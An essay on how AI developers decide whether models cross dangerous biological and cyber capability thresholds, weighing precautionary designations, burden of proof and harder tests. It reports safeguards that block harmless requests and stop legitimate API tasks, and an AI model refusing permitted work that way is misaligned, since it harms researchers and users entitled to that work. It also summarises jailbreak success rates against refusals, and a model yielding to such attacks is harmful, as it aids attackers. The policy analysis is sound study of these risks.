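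Much of the public evidence against CB-2 comes from people who found flaws in the models' work. In one exercise described by Hindustan Times, biology experts used Mythos to draw up detailed plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Even the best plans had flaws, and one evaluator noted that the model had suggested steps that would guarantee failure. These mistakes are evidence of a limit, since the rarest experts would presumably not make them. They are weaker evidence about what a well-funded group could do with the model, because such a group could test a plan in the laboratory, find the flaw and ask the model again.

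The threshold also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers would seem closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

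Anthropic handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower one, so it applied the stronger protections. In 2026 it was unsure whether its models had reached the higher one, and concluded that they had not. If "some uncertainty" means even a 5 per cent chance that a model has the capability, and missing the capability is 50 times as bad as wrongly presuming it, then it is better to presume it. Missing a model that can help create a new weapon could be far more than 50 times as bad.

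The difference matters less if the model has strong safeguards anyway. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the more widely available version of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and it limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. According to gentic.news, an AI news site, Anthropic introduced protections for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to both thresholds. A mistaken "no" then leads only to the harm that further measures would have prevented. Gentic.news also argues that missing evidence makes developers more likely to find that a threshold has not been crossed, and it proposes intermediate warning levels. Google's alert thresholds already work this way, and a similar level below CB-2 would have given Anthropic a way to act on its doubt.

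### Should developers have to prove that a model is safe?

Under EU chemicals law, a company has to justify leaving out a test. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed an international treaty to limit the computation used in AI training, want AI developers to have to prove more than that. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Miotti and Wasil would require "affirmative evidence of safety", which they say is common practice in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions.

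Miotti and Wasil accept that developers can't yet prove a model safe, and suggest broader assessments of whether risks stay below a set level. This is much more practical than requiring proof, which would amount to a ban on advanced models if nobody could provide it. Developers can instead be asked to show that a dangerous capability is improbable enough to justify ordinary safeguards, and to add stronger ones if they can't. A precautionary designation applies this approach to a single capability.

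The present arrangement is weak because developers judge their own evidence. This is a larger problem when a company decides that a capability is absent than when it decides that its model may be dangerous. A mistaken finding of absence could be far more harmful, and the company gains from making it, whereas reporting possible danger brings extra costs. Outside reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on findings of absence. Bennekou and colleagues similarly ask for stronger evidence to predict that a chemical poses no hazard than to predict that it poses one.

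Once a developer assumes that a model has a dangerous capability, it has to show that its safeguards work. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this change when models were beginning to do well on biology tests. Lawrence Chan of METR said that developers would have to stop arguing that a model cannot do dangerous things and start arguing that it cannot do them while people watch it closely. He thought at the time that the tests for this were far from ready.

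Safeguards are much safer to test than weapons skills, because testers only need to see whether a forbidden request gets through. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for cyber attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still get past these refusals. If each of ten jailbreaks had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one worked. The attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring.

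### The case for harder tests

Luca Righetti, a biosecurity researcher who later helped to lead the Active Site laboratory trial, thinks developers need more conclusive tests. A model can pass an easy test without being dangerous, so governments may lack evidence strong enough to justify a costly measure such as a pause in development. Righetti proposes starting with a test that would convince almost everyone and working backwards to a practical version. The starting point could be a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a virus from start to finish with a model's help, using a relatively harmless virus for safety.

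Waiting for a direct test is easier to justify when responding unnecessarily would cause a large loss. Suppose an unnecessary pause causes a loss of 25 units and a missed capability causes a loss of 50. If the probability that the capability exists is 10 per cent, a pause isn't justified, but a perfect test would be worth up to 5 units. If the response is instead to add safeguards that cause a loss of only 1 unit when they aren't needed, the same test is worth at most 0.9 units, and waiting for it may do more harm than adding the safeguards at once.

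The main difficulty is that harder tests take a long time. Developers released several better models before the results of the Active Site trial appeared. A clear positive result would still have been useful, because the newer models could probably do at least as well, but a negative result would have been weak evidence about them. Harder tests are therefore more useful for justifying burdensome measures than for clearing new models for release.

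Frequent precautionary designations could also make burdensome measures harder to justify. If companies keep announcing that they cannot rule out a catastrophe and none happens, officials may stop taking the announcements seriously, even though good safeguards may be why none happened. Developers can limit this problem by distinguishing presumptions from findings, as OpenAI did with Astra, and by saying beforehand which result would turn a presumption into a finding. Estimating the probability would also help, since "cannot rule out" could mean a 3 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance.

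### The cost to legitimate work

Safeguards also hinder people who mean no harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's protections may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's API stop. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

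The calculation sets the loss from needless safeguards at 1, but it could well be higher, because blocking a vaccine researcher or someone repairing a security flaw may itself lead to harm. If the loss is 5, the developer should presume that the model has the capability only when the probability is above 9 per cent. Raising the loss from 1 to 5 would change the decision for a capability with a probability of 5 per cent, but not for one with a probability of 30 per cent.

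Developers can also reduce the burden on legitimate users by blocking less. Anthropic designed its protections for Opus 4 to stop long exchanges that would guide someone through making a weapon, not to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also exempts some vetted organisations from parts of the filtering and continues to monitor them. The exemptions work well for large laboratories that already have a relationship with Anthropic, but small or new research groups without one are more likely to face the full restrictions.
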